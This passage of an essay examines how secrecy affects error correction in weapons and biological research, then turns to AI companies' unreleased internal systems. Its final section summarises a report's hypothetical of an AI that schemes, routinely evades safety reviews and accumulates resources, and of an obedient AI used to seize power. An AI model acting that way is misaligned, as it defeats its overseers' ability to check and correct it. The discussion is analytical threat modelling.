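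His other main example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. The plan would fail if an attacker could release many decoys that the defence could not tell from warheads. Work on such countermeasures was secret, so the public debate became a contest between experts who interpreted hidden information in opposite ways. Kantrowitz proposed "uncoupled open programs", cheap academic research projects with no connection to the classified work. The designs of actual decoys would remain secret, while academics studied the underlying science in public. If they found a countermeasure that the defence could not handle, they would prove the critics right. If the defence survived everything they suggested, the case for building it would be stronger.

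In a small experiment along these lines at Dartmouth College in 1985, four scientists, including Richard Garwin, a well-known critic of the plan, questioned one another about its technical basis. Reason reports that they found extensive agreement and narrowed the remaining disputes to specific questions. Most of the praise for the result came from Kantrowitz, who had invented the format.

Kantrowitz offered little other evidence. He admitted to the magazine that he still needed to study the history of secrecy, but said he expected it to show "a lot of Iran-Contras", referring to the scandal over Reagan officials' secret arms sales to Iran.

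### From weak weapons to catastrophe

Kantrowitz was writing about military strength and technical progress. If he is right, a country with too many secrets gets worse weapons, later and at a higher price, which is bad for the country but hardly a threat to humanity. His argument extends to existential catastrophe only if the uncorrected error is irreversible the first time it occurs. Releasing an artificial virus that killed everyone would be such an error, because nobody would be left to study it the way engineers study a crashed aircraft to improve the next one.

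Popper's method of trial and error cannot correct a mistake that leaves no chance of a second trial, whether the work is open or secret. Openness helps in such cases only if critics can find the flaw beforehand from designs, calculations or smaller tests.

Errors of this sort may also be unusually likely to persist in secret projects. If a missile does not fly, its makers find out at the first test. A one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster will probably not show up in a few tests, so a manager who does not want to believe in it can keep dismissing it. A secret project could therefore be fairly good at making a technology work but poor at noticing how it might go wrong.

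Kantrowitz's argument can also favour secrecy, because if secrecy slows research, a secret project will be slower to build anything dangerous. Suppose an open programme has a 40% chance of building a dangerous technology within ten years, and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if it succeeds. Its total risk is 0.4%. A secret programme might have only a 20% chance of success but a 3% chance of catastrophe if it succeeds, for a total of 0.6%. With these invented figures secrecy is worse, because it halves the chance of building the technology but triples the chance that the technology then causes a catastrophe. If secrecy raised the chance of catastrophe after success only to 1.5%, the total would be 0.3% and secrecy would be safer.

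### What outside reviewers add

The choice of reviewers can matter more than their number. Suppose a design has a fatal flaw and each reviewer independently has a 5% chance of finding it. The chance that twenty reviewers all miss it is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With two hundred reviewers, at least one would almost certainly find it.

But colleagues are rarely independent. They may have trained together, relied on the same computer model or accepted the same assumption. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that all the insiders share a blind spot that hides the flaw. The probability that twenty insiders all miss it is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.36, or about 0.55. With two hundred insiders, the probability is still 0.30, because adding reviewers doesn't help if they share the same blind spot.

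| Reviewers | Chance that all miss the flaw, no shared blind spot | Chance with a 0.3 risk that insiders share one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 insiders | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| 40 insiders | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| 200 insiders | Less than 0.0001 | 0.30 |
| 20 insiders and 20 outsiders | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The last row assumes that outsiders never have the insiders' blind spot. In practice they may share it, for example because they went to the same universities, and they will know the project less well. Yet even if each outsider had only a 0.02 chance of finding the flaw, the mixed group would miss it with probability 0.37, slightly less than the 0.39 for forty insiders. The outsiders could be people with a security clearance and no stake in the project rather than members of the public, so the calculation supports independent review more than publication.

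### A secret aircraft

Outsiders reviewed the US Navy's secret A-12 project, a stealth bomber designed for aircraft carriers, only late in its development. The flaw they found concerned cost and put nobody's safety at risk. The aircraft was under special security controls from the beginning, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991). In January 1988, the Navy awarded McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics the development contract, with a price ceiling of $4.777 billion.

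Wayne Abba, then a senior analyst in the Pentagon office that normally checked the figures on large contracts, writes in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (2026) that the office could not check the A-12 because the programme was too secret. It finally got access on 26 March 1990, during a wider review of military aircraft. One of Abba's colleagues received his clearance that day and promptly reported that the contract was a disaster. Gary Christle, the head of the office, confirmed that costs would exceed the ceiling by at least $1 billion. The Navy and the contractors had been forecasting that costs would stay below it.

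Some insiders could see that the programme's cost forecast was wrong. Investigators later found that its analysts had read the trend correctly but managers had not relied on their reports. One admiral had suppressed the bad figures to avoid distracting a senior official from approving the next stage. The forecast survived because the people who wanted to keep it had the power to protect it.

Finding the error did not lead officials to correct it either. John Betti, the Pentagon's head of procurement, heard the new estimate on 4 April. He preferred the assurances of the Navy and the contractors because he regarded Christle as "a new kid on the block" on this aircraft. On 26 April the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, announced that the programme would continue. On 31 May the Navy took up an option to buy six aircraft for $1.198 billion. The next day the contractors told the Navy that their costs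 would exceed the ceiling by more than they could absorb.

The Navy cancelled the contract in January 1991. By then the government had spent almost $2.7 billion on it, according to *Naval Aviation* (1991), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. Accounts differ on whether the warning had reached Cheney. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that a Navy inquiry found it never did, while Abba writes that an official mentioned the billion-dollar estimate to Cheney at a briefing on 5 April.

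Secrecy contributed to the A-12's problems. Aviation Week (1990) reported that Navy headquarters never received one of the routine reports on the A-12, because the software for preparing it was on a computer in a place without security clearance. But the Department of Defense Inspector General repeated the Navy inquiry's conclusion that the existing controls could have revealed the problem if people had operated them properly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* lists excessive secrecy as one of several causes, including over-optimistic contractors and officials who were reluctant to challenge their superiors. Cost overruns are also common in programmes that are not secret. And Abba is not a neutral witness, since his own office turned out to be right.

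Comparing many secret projects with many open ones would be better. RAND, an American research organisation, has tracked the costs and schedules of more than 300 major defence programmes since the 1960s, but its database is unclassified, so it is little use for this. Harrison (2009), in *Classified Funding in the FY 2010 Defense Budget Request*, calls the record of secret procurement "mixed". He lists successes, such as the Corona spy satellites and the B-2 bomber, and failures, such as a later spy-satellite programme that the government cancelled in 2005 at a reported loss of $4 billion. He finds that secret programmes usually get less oversight, though some produce equipment faster.

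The writer Sharon Weinberger argued that secrecy had protected Pentagon research on antimatter weapons, psychics and telepathy from outside scrutiny (Los Angeles Times, 2006). These projects are good examples of errors surviving for lack of critics. They also illustrate the other side of Kantrowitz's argument, since money spent on telepathy is not spent on technology that works.

### Does the damage grow with time?

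Kantrowitz's claim that corruption spreads implies that the harm from secrecy grows over time. Suppose secrecy brings an organisation 10 units of benefit a year. If it also does 4 units of harm every year, it is worth keeping indefinitely. But if it does 1 unit of harm in the first year and the harm rises by 1 unit each year, the harm exceeds the benefit from the eleventh year on, and the organisation should have opened up by then.

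Will Bradshaw and Gregory Lewis debated this in an online discussion of the essay. Bradshaw found Kantrowitz's reasoning plausible but thinly supported. He worried that the gains from secrecy are visible early while the damage is hidden and comes later, so an organisation could keep its good reputation long after secrecy had begun to harm it. Lewis, who works on the risk of biological attack, agreed that secrecy has drawbacks but saw no sign that they steadily grow. The NSA, DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and the large defence contractors have done secret work for decades, and their work in the 1980s did not look dramatically worse to him than their work in the 1950s. He admitted that bigger budgets might have masked a decline, but thought that anyone claiming a decline should have to show evidence of it.

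Bradshaw agreed that this was probably the key uncertainty. He replied that Kantrowitz could explain away the atomic bomb as a wartime success, and that a real counterexample would have to come from an institution with a long history of secret research. The NSA and Lockheed both provide examples. In 1974, the NSA was more than twenty years old and already knew about differential cryptanalysis. Lockheed's secret design office, founded during the Second World War, produced the SR-71 spy plane in the 1960s and the F-117 stealth aircraft around 1980. These successes are difficult to reconcile with the idea that secret institutions inevitably decay, though they do not prove that secrecy did no harm.

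Oversight of secret programmes can also recover. From the mid-1980s, Congress repeatedly complained that the Pentagon was withholding information about its most secret programmes. GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (1992) found that oversight of these programmes had since increased. More oversight does not guarantee fewer mistakes, but it removes some of the protection that Kantrowitz thought would let corruption spread.

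Bradshaw himself pointed out that private companies are another difficulty for the theory, since they routinely develop products in secret and most do not become dysfunctional. One possible reason he gave is that companies that do bad work quickly lose ground to competitors. He also suggested that their secret projects may be shorter than a government's, and that they may find it easier to bring in outside experts under confidentiality agreements.

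The explanation from competition gives little reason for confidence about existential risk. A market corrects errors when customers notice them and the careless company loses money. It does much less to reduce a small chance of a disaster that would mostly harm other people, and it cannot replace a failed company with a better one if the failure also kills the customers.

### Telling some people and not others

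Lewis proposed sharing information in whatever way most helps well-meaning people relative to dangerous ones. Often that means publishing it, for example if nobody would misuse it or if anyone who would misuse it already knows it. Otherwise it may be better to tell only the people who can use it well. His example was the FBI, which may be better than terrorists at finding weaknesses that terrorists could exploit, and would be unwise to blog about them. He granted that selective sharing can backfire, as in computer security, where defenders who withhold their discoveries may fall behind attackers who trade tricks freely.

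Compulsory openness has another drawback that Kantrowitz overlooked. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026), a theoretical paper about managers who have to answer for their choices, gives an example of a manager who would run two projects if he could keep one confidential. If he has to disclose everything and the cost of disclosure is high enough, he drops one. Openness would then help eliminate errors but reduce the number of trials. The paper concludes only that managers under scrutiny will want to choose what they reveal, not that secrecy is generally best.

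The best statistical evidence comes from wartime patents. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied inventions that the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep secret during the Second World War. The office issued more than 11,000 such orders, and Gross found 8,475 of the secret applications in the records of three government agencies. Of those, 6,353 had become patents by 1979. The government lifted most of the orders at the end of November 1945, so an invention from 1940 might have stayed secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared the secret patents with others of the same year and type, and checked whether longer secrecy made a difference.

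Secrecy reduced follow-up work on inventions from companies without contracts in the government's wartime research programme. Measured against comparable patents, these companies' secret patents from 1945, near the end of the war, were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. The difference was clearest in inventions from three or four years later and then faded, which suggests a temporary gap in follow-up work more than a permanent loss. The secrecy orders also achieved their purpose, since new technical terms from the secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or in books until the war was over.

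Gross counted later inventions, so his results are better evidence about trial than about the elimination of error. For nearly all the patents, the orders lasted five years at most, so the results cannot settle what decades of secrecy would do. But they offer some support for Lewis. Among companies that did have government research contracts, Gross found no detectable loss of follow-up invention. That may be because those companies could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, but it may also be because they had a government customer to keep them working on the same problems.

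## What happened when weapons research was done in secret?

Weapons programmes have hidden more dangerous work than the patents Gross studied, and often for longer. Three left enough records to show who judged the danger and when everyone else found out: the American atomic bomb project, the US Atomic Energy Commission's radiation experiments, and the Soviet biological weapons programme.

### Szilard's campaign for silence

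The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. If a neutron striking one atom released more than one new neutron, those could strike further atoms, and the reaction would multiply. Szilard saw that this might make a bomb possible. He told few people, and in 1936 he gave his patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

In January 1939, news spread that the German chemist Otto Hahn had split the uranium atom. Szilard, by then in New York, expected other physicists to think of a chain reaction and wanted to ask them to keep quiet. A bad cold delayed him, according to the philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all had the idea independently within about a week. Szilard persuaded Fermi to hold back from publishing, but Joliot-Curie's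 team in Paris published in *Nature* in March and April. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the war office started a secret project immediately afterwards.

Any good physicist who had heard about fission could now reach the idea, so physicists in New York could not keep it from Berlin by staying silent. Szilard had more success keeping later results secret. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a few American scientists began voluntarily withholding their fission research from journals in early 1940, and this was established practice by the middle of the year.

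The most important result they withheld was Fermi's finding that very pure graphite could slow neutrons down, as a reactor requires. German researchers also tested graphite but wrongly concluded that it wouldn't work. They relied instead on heavy water, which came mainly from a plant in occupied Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged, and they never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. British scientists made the same mistake, but the Americans told them about it. Kantrowitz valued openness because it corrects errors, but the Americans were wise to keep this result from Germany because sharing it could have corrected the German error.

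Ord thinks Fermi's silence probably forced the Germans to depend on heavy water. He also points out that Soviet physicists published accurate measurements of graphite in a prominent American journal in 1940, and the Germans do not seem to have noticed. They might have missed a paper by Fermi as well, though they had more reason to read his work. Germany's programme was also held back because many of its best physicists had fled the Nazis and the government gave the work low priority. The silence may have delayed a German bomb, but nobody can say by how much.

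Another case gives a better idea of how long silence can delay rivals. In May 1940, the physicist Louis Turner agreed at Szilard's request not to publish an idea that pointed towards a plutonium bomb. German physicists worked out the same idea in July, so his silence delayed them by at most two months. The Soviets learned of it only in 1943, through spies. An American team had published a strong hint in 1940, when it reported the discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, but the Soviets overlooked the article for three years. They did notice that the names of prominent physicists had disappeared from the journals, and concluded that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

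Information was also shared poorly between allies. For two years the American programme overlooked a basic flaw in its thinking about a uranium bomb, until the British explained the flaw and the solution. When the British sent a report on their latest results, Lyman Briggs, who ran the American programme, kept it from his scientists for five months. The physicist Mark Oliphant had to fly from Britain to find out why nobody had replied.

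### What Congress did not know and Stalin did

The American programme, by then called the Manhattan Project, employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. Most of them did not know what they were making. Most members of Congress voted to fund the project without knowing its purpose, although officials told a few congressional leaders in 1944. A review of Alex Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data* in the Los Angeles Review of Books suggests that the funding was secret partly because Congress would never have set aside money for an untested weapon that eventually cost $2 billion, and because secrecy meant that nobody yet had to answer for the result.

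Harry Truman had investigated rumours about the Manhattan Project as a senator, but he received no proper account of it until twelve days after he became president in April 1945. By then, Stalin knew more about it than Truman did. John Cairncross, a British official, had passed the Soviets a summary of the British report, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs had described the plutonium bomb's design to them in detail. Spying also helped the Soviets correct mistakes. Their physicists had concluded in 1940 that a reactor could not work with natural uranium, and only reconsidered in 1943 when they learned that the Americans and the British were building reactors that used it.

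General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected its scientists to talk once they went home. In August 1945 he published an official account, the Smyth Report, to specify what they could discuss and what would get them prosecuted. His critics thought he had given away too much. The historian Michael Gordin, whom *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes, judges that they were "more right than wrong", though neither Groves nor his critics yet knew how much Soviet agents had already taken. According to Ord, the Soviets compared two editions of the report line by line, found that the Americans had deleted a sentence about a problem with reactors, and concluded that the problem was important.

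The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the Americans. Secrecy had hidden the American bomb project from the country's elected representatives more effectively than from the Soviet Union. A legislature depends on officials to tell it what they are doing, whereas a foreign government can send spies into a laboratory. Officials continued to withhold information from Congress after the Second World War. In 1951, the defence secretary, George Marshall, would not tell the congressional committee responsible for nuclear weapons how many the country had, although the committee had a legal right to know.

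Secrecy can also make governments race against a rival who has fallen behind or never started. Fear of a German bomb drove many Manhattan Project scientists, but German officials had decided in 1942 against an all-out effort. Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. Ord still thinks the race was reasonable, given what the Americans could know, and is surprised that they and the British spied so little on Germany.

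A similar mistake influenced the presidential election of 1960. John F. Kennedy accused the government of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in missiles. Secret flights over Soviet territory had produced evidence against this "missile gap", but Quist explains that Kennedy's opponent could not reveal it. Kennedy won narrowly, and America quickly built up its own missile force in the following years.

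### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss bomb designs. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If this released enough energy to heat the surrounding air in the same way, the reaction would spread around the world. Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to run such a risk.

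Hans Bethe, an expert on fusion who later headed the project's theoretical division, checked Teller's calculation. In a 1982 interview that Nautilus quotes, he said, "I didn't believe it from the first minute," and explained that Teller had made unjustified assumptions. In 1991 he told another interviewer that the question did not cross his mind during the first test, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. He worried instead that a component he had helped design would fail. But James Conant, one of the project's overseers, briefly thought when he saw the flash that the atmosphere had caught fire.

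Bethe had a good theory but few measurements. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) write in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that nobody had data on how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the scientists could not call ignition impossible. In August 1946, a year after the test, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report, LA-602. It is not clear how closely they followed the wartime calculations.

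Hot air gains energy from fusion and loses it as radiation, and the reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. The three physicists divided the losses by the gains to get a safety factor, where a value below one would mean danger. They deliberately exaggerated the risk, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei fuse about as easily as their size allows. Even so, the lowest safety factor they found was about 1.6, at a temperature a little above 100 billion degrees. A bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees, where the margin is far wider. The report still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

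Experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee in the early 1950s showed that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. Alexander Zucker, one of the physicists who made the measurements, recalled that security rules prevented anyone from telling him directly why they mattered. He could still measure fusion, but he could hardly have suggested a better test for a danger that nobody had explained to him.

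In March 1946, Bethe told the public in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a bomb could not ignite the air. Wiescher and Langanke date the declassification of LA-602 to 1979, so outsiders waited 33 years for the detailed argument. Also in 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, published a more thorough analysis that ruled out ignition of the air or the oceans, confirming that the wartime scientists had been right.

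The American scientists had reached the right answer without any outside review, and they badly wanted the bomb to be safe to test. Ord argues that a handful of scientists from one country should not have decided for everyone on Earth whether the check was thorough enough. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, found no evidence that they ever put the question to American political leaders. In Germany the question did reach Hitler, according to the memoirs of his armaments minister, Albert Speer, who wrote that Hitler disliked the thought that the Earth might turn into a glowing star under his rule. The American scientists were more competent than Hitler, but they answered to fewer people on this question than one would expect in a democracy.

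The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton in 1959 and reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded three in a million. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* covers both this figure and Bethe's denial that anyone had calculated it. Whoever is right, three in a million is a strange limit for a few people to set. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all equals about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone born later.

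The Castle Bravo test in the Pacific weakened confidence in secret calculations in 1954. Scientists at Los Alamos, the main American weapons laboratory, had predicted a yield of 5 megatons, but the actual yield was three times as large. They had wrongly assumed that part of the bomb's fuel would not contribute. The fallout spread much further than planned and reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Ord uses the mistake as a warning against trusting the earlier calculation, in LA-602, that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, since the scientists knew more about fusion by 1954 and had spent longer on the problem. The comparison is a little unfair because the Bravo team needed an accurate prediction, while LA-602 needed only to show that energy losses exceed gains under exaggerated assumptions.

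The scientists also studied other ways their weapons might endanger everyone. In 1945, Los Alamos scientists estimated that between 10 and 100 "Supers", their name for the hydrogen bombs they hoped to build, could imperil humanity. Wellerstein circulated the document online in 2014, according to Business Insider's *Here's how many 'super nukes' American scientists thought it would take*. In *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, Reines (1947) estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to contaminate the air, and the report's cover lists classification reviews as recent as 2024. The scientists kept these estimates from the public, who therefore could not use them to argue about how many bombs to build.

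### Experiments that the Atomic Energy Commission hid

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and then for the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over America's nuclear programme in January 1947, secretly injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium. They wanted to learn how long it stays in the body so they could set safety limits for workers. Several of the patients were not terminally ill, although the Los Angeles Review of Books describes them that way. Elmer Allen, who was injected in 1947, lived until 1991.

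The fullest account is the 1995 report of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton set up in 1994. The committee had access to classified records and examined experiments from 1944 to 1974. It found that, with at most one exception, the patients injected with plutonium had not knowingly agreed to an experiment that offered them no medical benefit.

In April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), ordered staff to classify documents about human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". He did not claim that an enemy could use them. The AEC was using a secrecy system meant for bomb designs to protect itself from patients and courts. Outsiders could not tell which documents were dangerous and which were only embarrassing, because both carried the same secret stamp.

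That same year, the AEC's general manager wrote letters requiring doctors to obtain consent and to have some hope of helping the patient. The committee found little evidence that most researchers heard about these rules. So some people at the AEC saw the ethical problem, as some Navy analysts saw the A-12's costs rising, but nobody outside could make the AEC listen to them.

A newsletter revealed the plutonium injections in 1976, and a congressional report described them again in 1986, but the public took little notice. In 1993 Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the *Albuquerque Tribune*, identified several of the patients by name. Hazel O'Leary, Clinton's energy secretary, soon began to release the records, but by then almost all the patients were dead. The committee treated concealment as a wrong in itself, recommending compensation where officials had hidden an experiment to avoid embarrassment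 or lawsuits.

Most of the roughly 4,000 experiments the committee identified probably harmed nobody. They typically used small amounts of radioactive material to follow chemicals through the body. Some unethical experiments were not secret. At the Fernald School in Massachusetts, researchers fed boys breakfast cereal containing radioactive tracers and published the results in scientific journals, but the letters to the boys' parents did not mention radiation. Doctors in the Tuskegee syphilis study also published papers about their untreated patients from 1936 onwards, yet the study continued until 1972. These papers did not help the men, who did not read medical journals and had no say in the research.

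The AEC was also secretive about fallout, the radioactive dust from its bomb tests, which affected far more people than the injections did. It played down the harm to Pacific islanders and to Native Americans in the Southwest. Quist, who accepts that governments need some secrets, thinks unnecessary secrecy about fallout probably did much to destroy the AEC's credibility. Lost credibility could matter in an emergency, when officials need people to believe a warning.

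### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began falling ill with what looked like pneumonia. Many died within days. The victims lived or worked near a military laboratory that was part of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union had promised to have no such programme when it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 without an inspection system.

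Pathologists at a local hospital soon recognised anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, seized meat from private sellers and vaccinated tens of thousands of people. The KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated hospital records, but two pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid their notes and tissue samples.

Russian émigrés in West Germany published reports of the outbreak in autumn 1979, and the American government raised the matter publicly in March 1980. The Soviets again blamed contaminated meat. They eventually reported 64 deaths, which was almost correct, so they lied more about the cause than the scale. In 1988 they sent doctors to the United States to present their account. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and one of the best-informed outsiders, called it plausible, but he had no way to examine the patients' records or visit the laboratory.

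After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk to investigate. They interviewed survivors and relatives of the dead, and worked out where each victim had been during the day in early April. Most had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long that ran south from the military laboratory. Animals had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The team checked weather records and found that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. Contaminated meat would not have produced this pattern. In a 1994 study in *Science*, they documented at least 66 deaths and concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the laboratory.

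Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, who had been the Communist Party's chief in the region in 1979, had already told a newspaper in May 1992 that military research caused the outbreak. Some Russian officials later went back to denying it. The government has never published a full account of what went wrong in the laboratory, so nobody can say whether secrecy caused the accident. But because the work was secret, the army could do it in a city of more than a million people who had no chance to object, and local doctors had to discover for themselves what they were treating.

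In *Balancing National Security Concerns with Scientific Openness*, a 1999 talk, the physicist Michael May, a former director of the Livermore laboratory, describes a similar problem in Soviet weapons research generally. He argues that barriers between laboratories, between ministries, and between scientists with and without security clearance kept the Soviets from using their best ideas. May had an interest in praising the more open American system, and the Soviet Union's weaker economy also held it back. If May is right, though, the barriers had one good effect in this case, because they kept a biological weapons programme from using its best ideas.

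Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, and it kept growing after the treaty and after the accident. Western governments suspected it for years, but got detailed confirmation only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, another senior scientist, emigrated in 1992 and wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, but the Soviets could not check this to their satisfaction, so they kept competing with a programme that no longer existed.

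### Dangerous research in the open

Biologists faced a possible danger of their own making in the 1970s, and they handled it differently. They had learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some worried that a harmless bacterium might acquire genes that made it dangerous and then escape. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments. Researchers largely complied.

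In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how the work could resume. Journalists attended. The participants agreed to match safety precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment and to postpone the most dangerous ones. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research, issued guidelines based on this approach in 1976.

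In both 1942 and 1974, the scientists doing the work noticed the danger. Teller's colleagues told one superior about it, and a handful of people settled the question. Berg's group published its concern, so others could question it. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings and paused some of the research at Harvard and MIT. A panel of ordinary residents studied the evidence for several months and recommended letting the research continue with extra precautions. The panel resembled the jury that Kemp imagines for the first atomic test, but it approved the research.

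Asilomar has its limits as a model. Biologists, who had an interest in resuming their work, dominated the meeting and left biological weapons off the agenda. The feared accidents did not happen, and the institutes relaxed their rules within a few years. The conference therefore shows that open research can pause to consider a danger, but not that the pause prevented a disaster. It also could not restrain people who chose to work in secret. At the time, the Soviet government was setting up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, to use the new genetics for weapons.

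Unclassified laboratories have fatal accidents too. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham's medical school in England, caught smallpox. She was the last person known to have died of the disease. The World Health Organization had already expressed concern about conditions in the laboratory, and an official inquiry later criticised its safety. Investigators still disagree about how the virus reached her. In 2004, researchers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS, and it spread to others. Nine people fell ill, and one of them, the mother of an infected student, died.

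| Accident | Type of laboratory | Known deaths | Time until the public learned the likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, 1978 | University | 1 | Weeks |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Secret military | At least 66 | 13 years for an official admission |
| Beijing, 2004 | Civilian state institute | 1 | About a month |

The table can't show whether secret laboratories have more accidents, because their accidents are the least likely to become known. The difference in deaths may also have little to do with secrecy, since deaths depend heavily on how much material was released. The last column is better evidence of secrecy's effects. In Birmingham, doctors and health officials knew the likely source almost at once, and could trace and vaccinate the people Parker had met. The mistake killed one person, but identifying it did not take thirteen years. Publishing dangerous biological research creates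 a separate problem, an information hazard, because a reader might copy it, but the Birmingham authorities could announce an outbreak without publishing any methods.

### How far these cases go

Three programmes are a small sample, and all of them became known. Programmes that are still secret may have had worse accidents, or may have been run carefully for decades and given no one a reason to disclose them. Historians also tend to write about programmes in which something went wrong.

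None of the programmes ended civilisation. However, if each of 100 independent secret projects carried a 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe, there would still be a 37% chance that none of them caused one. And if one had wiped out humanity, nobody would have survived to record it. The record therefore cannot establish that secret research is safe, or that it is likely to kill everybody.

People in charge of secret weapons programmes have used secrecy to avoid blame, and their victims could do little about it for years. It is much less certain that such secrecy raises the risk of extinction. In the closest case, a few people privately assessed whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and correctly concluded that it would not.

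If Szilard and Fermi's silence about graphite even slightly reduced Hitler's chance of getting a bomb, it may have saved more lives than the plutonium injections and the Sverdlovsk accident took. But they could withhold a measurement from a wartime enemy without hiding an experiment from its subjects or the cause of an epidemic from the doctors treating it.

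## What do AI companies keep from outsiders, and how has that affected safety?

AI companies hide their training methods from rivals, as other firms protect trade secrets. They also withhold information that matters to people who aren't competitors, such as which unreleased systems they are using, what those systems can do and what has gone wrong with them. Much of this information concerns internal deployment, which can begin months before a model is released.

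Once AI systems do a large share of AI research, a system that outsiders have never seen will help build its successor, and the successor may inherit its faults. Testing a prototype car before sale doesn't carry this risk, because the prototype doesn't design the next car.

Outsiders normally help find such faults. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that companies often make improvements when problems with a released system become visible. Internal systems don't face this pressure. According to the same paper, the law adds little pressure, because most duties to disclose begin only when a company releases a system.

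### Two scenarios from Apollo Research

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, gave two reasons why companies might keep their best systems to themselves. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a system that can do their work may be worth more inside the company than as a product. Selling the system would also let competitors use it.

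The report had few examples because companies had published so little. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee said that in May 2022 the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Safe Superintelligence says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, which suggests that it will release nothing until it has built one.

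Internal systems may also have weaker safeguards than public ones. Developers usually train public models to refuse harmful requests, but their researchers work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with every request. An internal system might be able to read the company's secret code, run experiments on its chips or change the software that trains its successors. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes this as speculative, because outsiders could not see what permissions the companies granted.

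One of the report's two scenarios, loss of control, starts from an estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, so that a developer can match last year's performance with a third of the computing power. The report then supposes that AI researchers raise this to ninefold a year. A year's progress at the old pace would then take six months, because 9^0.5 = 3. The report calls this tripling the rate of progress, but because the growth compounds, the rate only doubles. Tripling it would require a 27-fold (3³) improvement a year, and the old year's progress would take four months. The example therefore understates the speed-up it is meant to illustrate.

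Faster progress leaves less time to test each system before the next one replaces it. This would be especially dangerous if a system were scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The report describes a hypothetical system assigned to improve AI research. It cuts training costs to a third, so its developers give it more computing power and freedom. Safety reviews slow it down, and whenever it gets around one, it finishes more work and its training reinforces the behaviour. Eventually it routinely evades oversight and gathers resources, although nobody asked it to.

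In the other scenario, the system obeys the people who control it, and they use it to gain economic or political power. Outsiders might not notice either scenario, because better software can speed up research without a visible new data centre.

The report recommends that companies test for scheming before they use a system internally, restrict who may use it, and set up two internal bodies to oversee it. It also recommends that they tell selected officials what their internal systems can do and work with governments to plan for emergencies. All these recommendations are addressed to the companies, so an unwilling company could ignore them.

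### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind about openness

Daniel Kokotajlo made a broader argument the same month in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that developers typically announced a frontier ability three to nine months after it first existed. He expected companies to hide AGI for longer because they would fear a public backlash, fiercer competition and perhaps a government order to stop.

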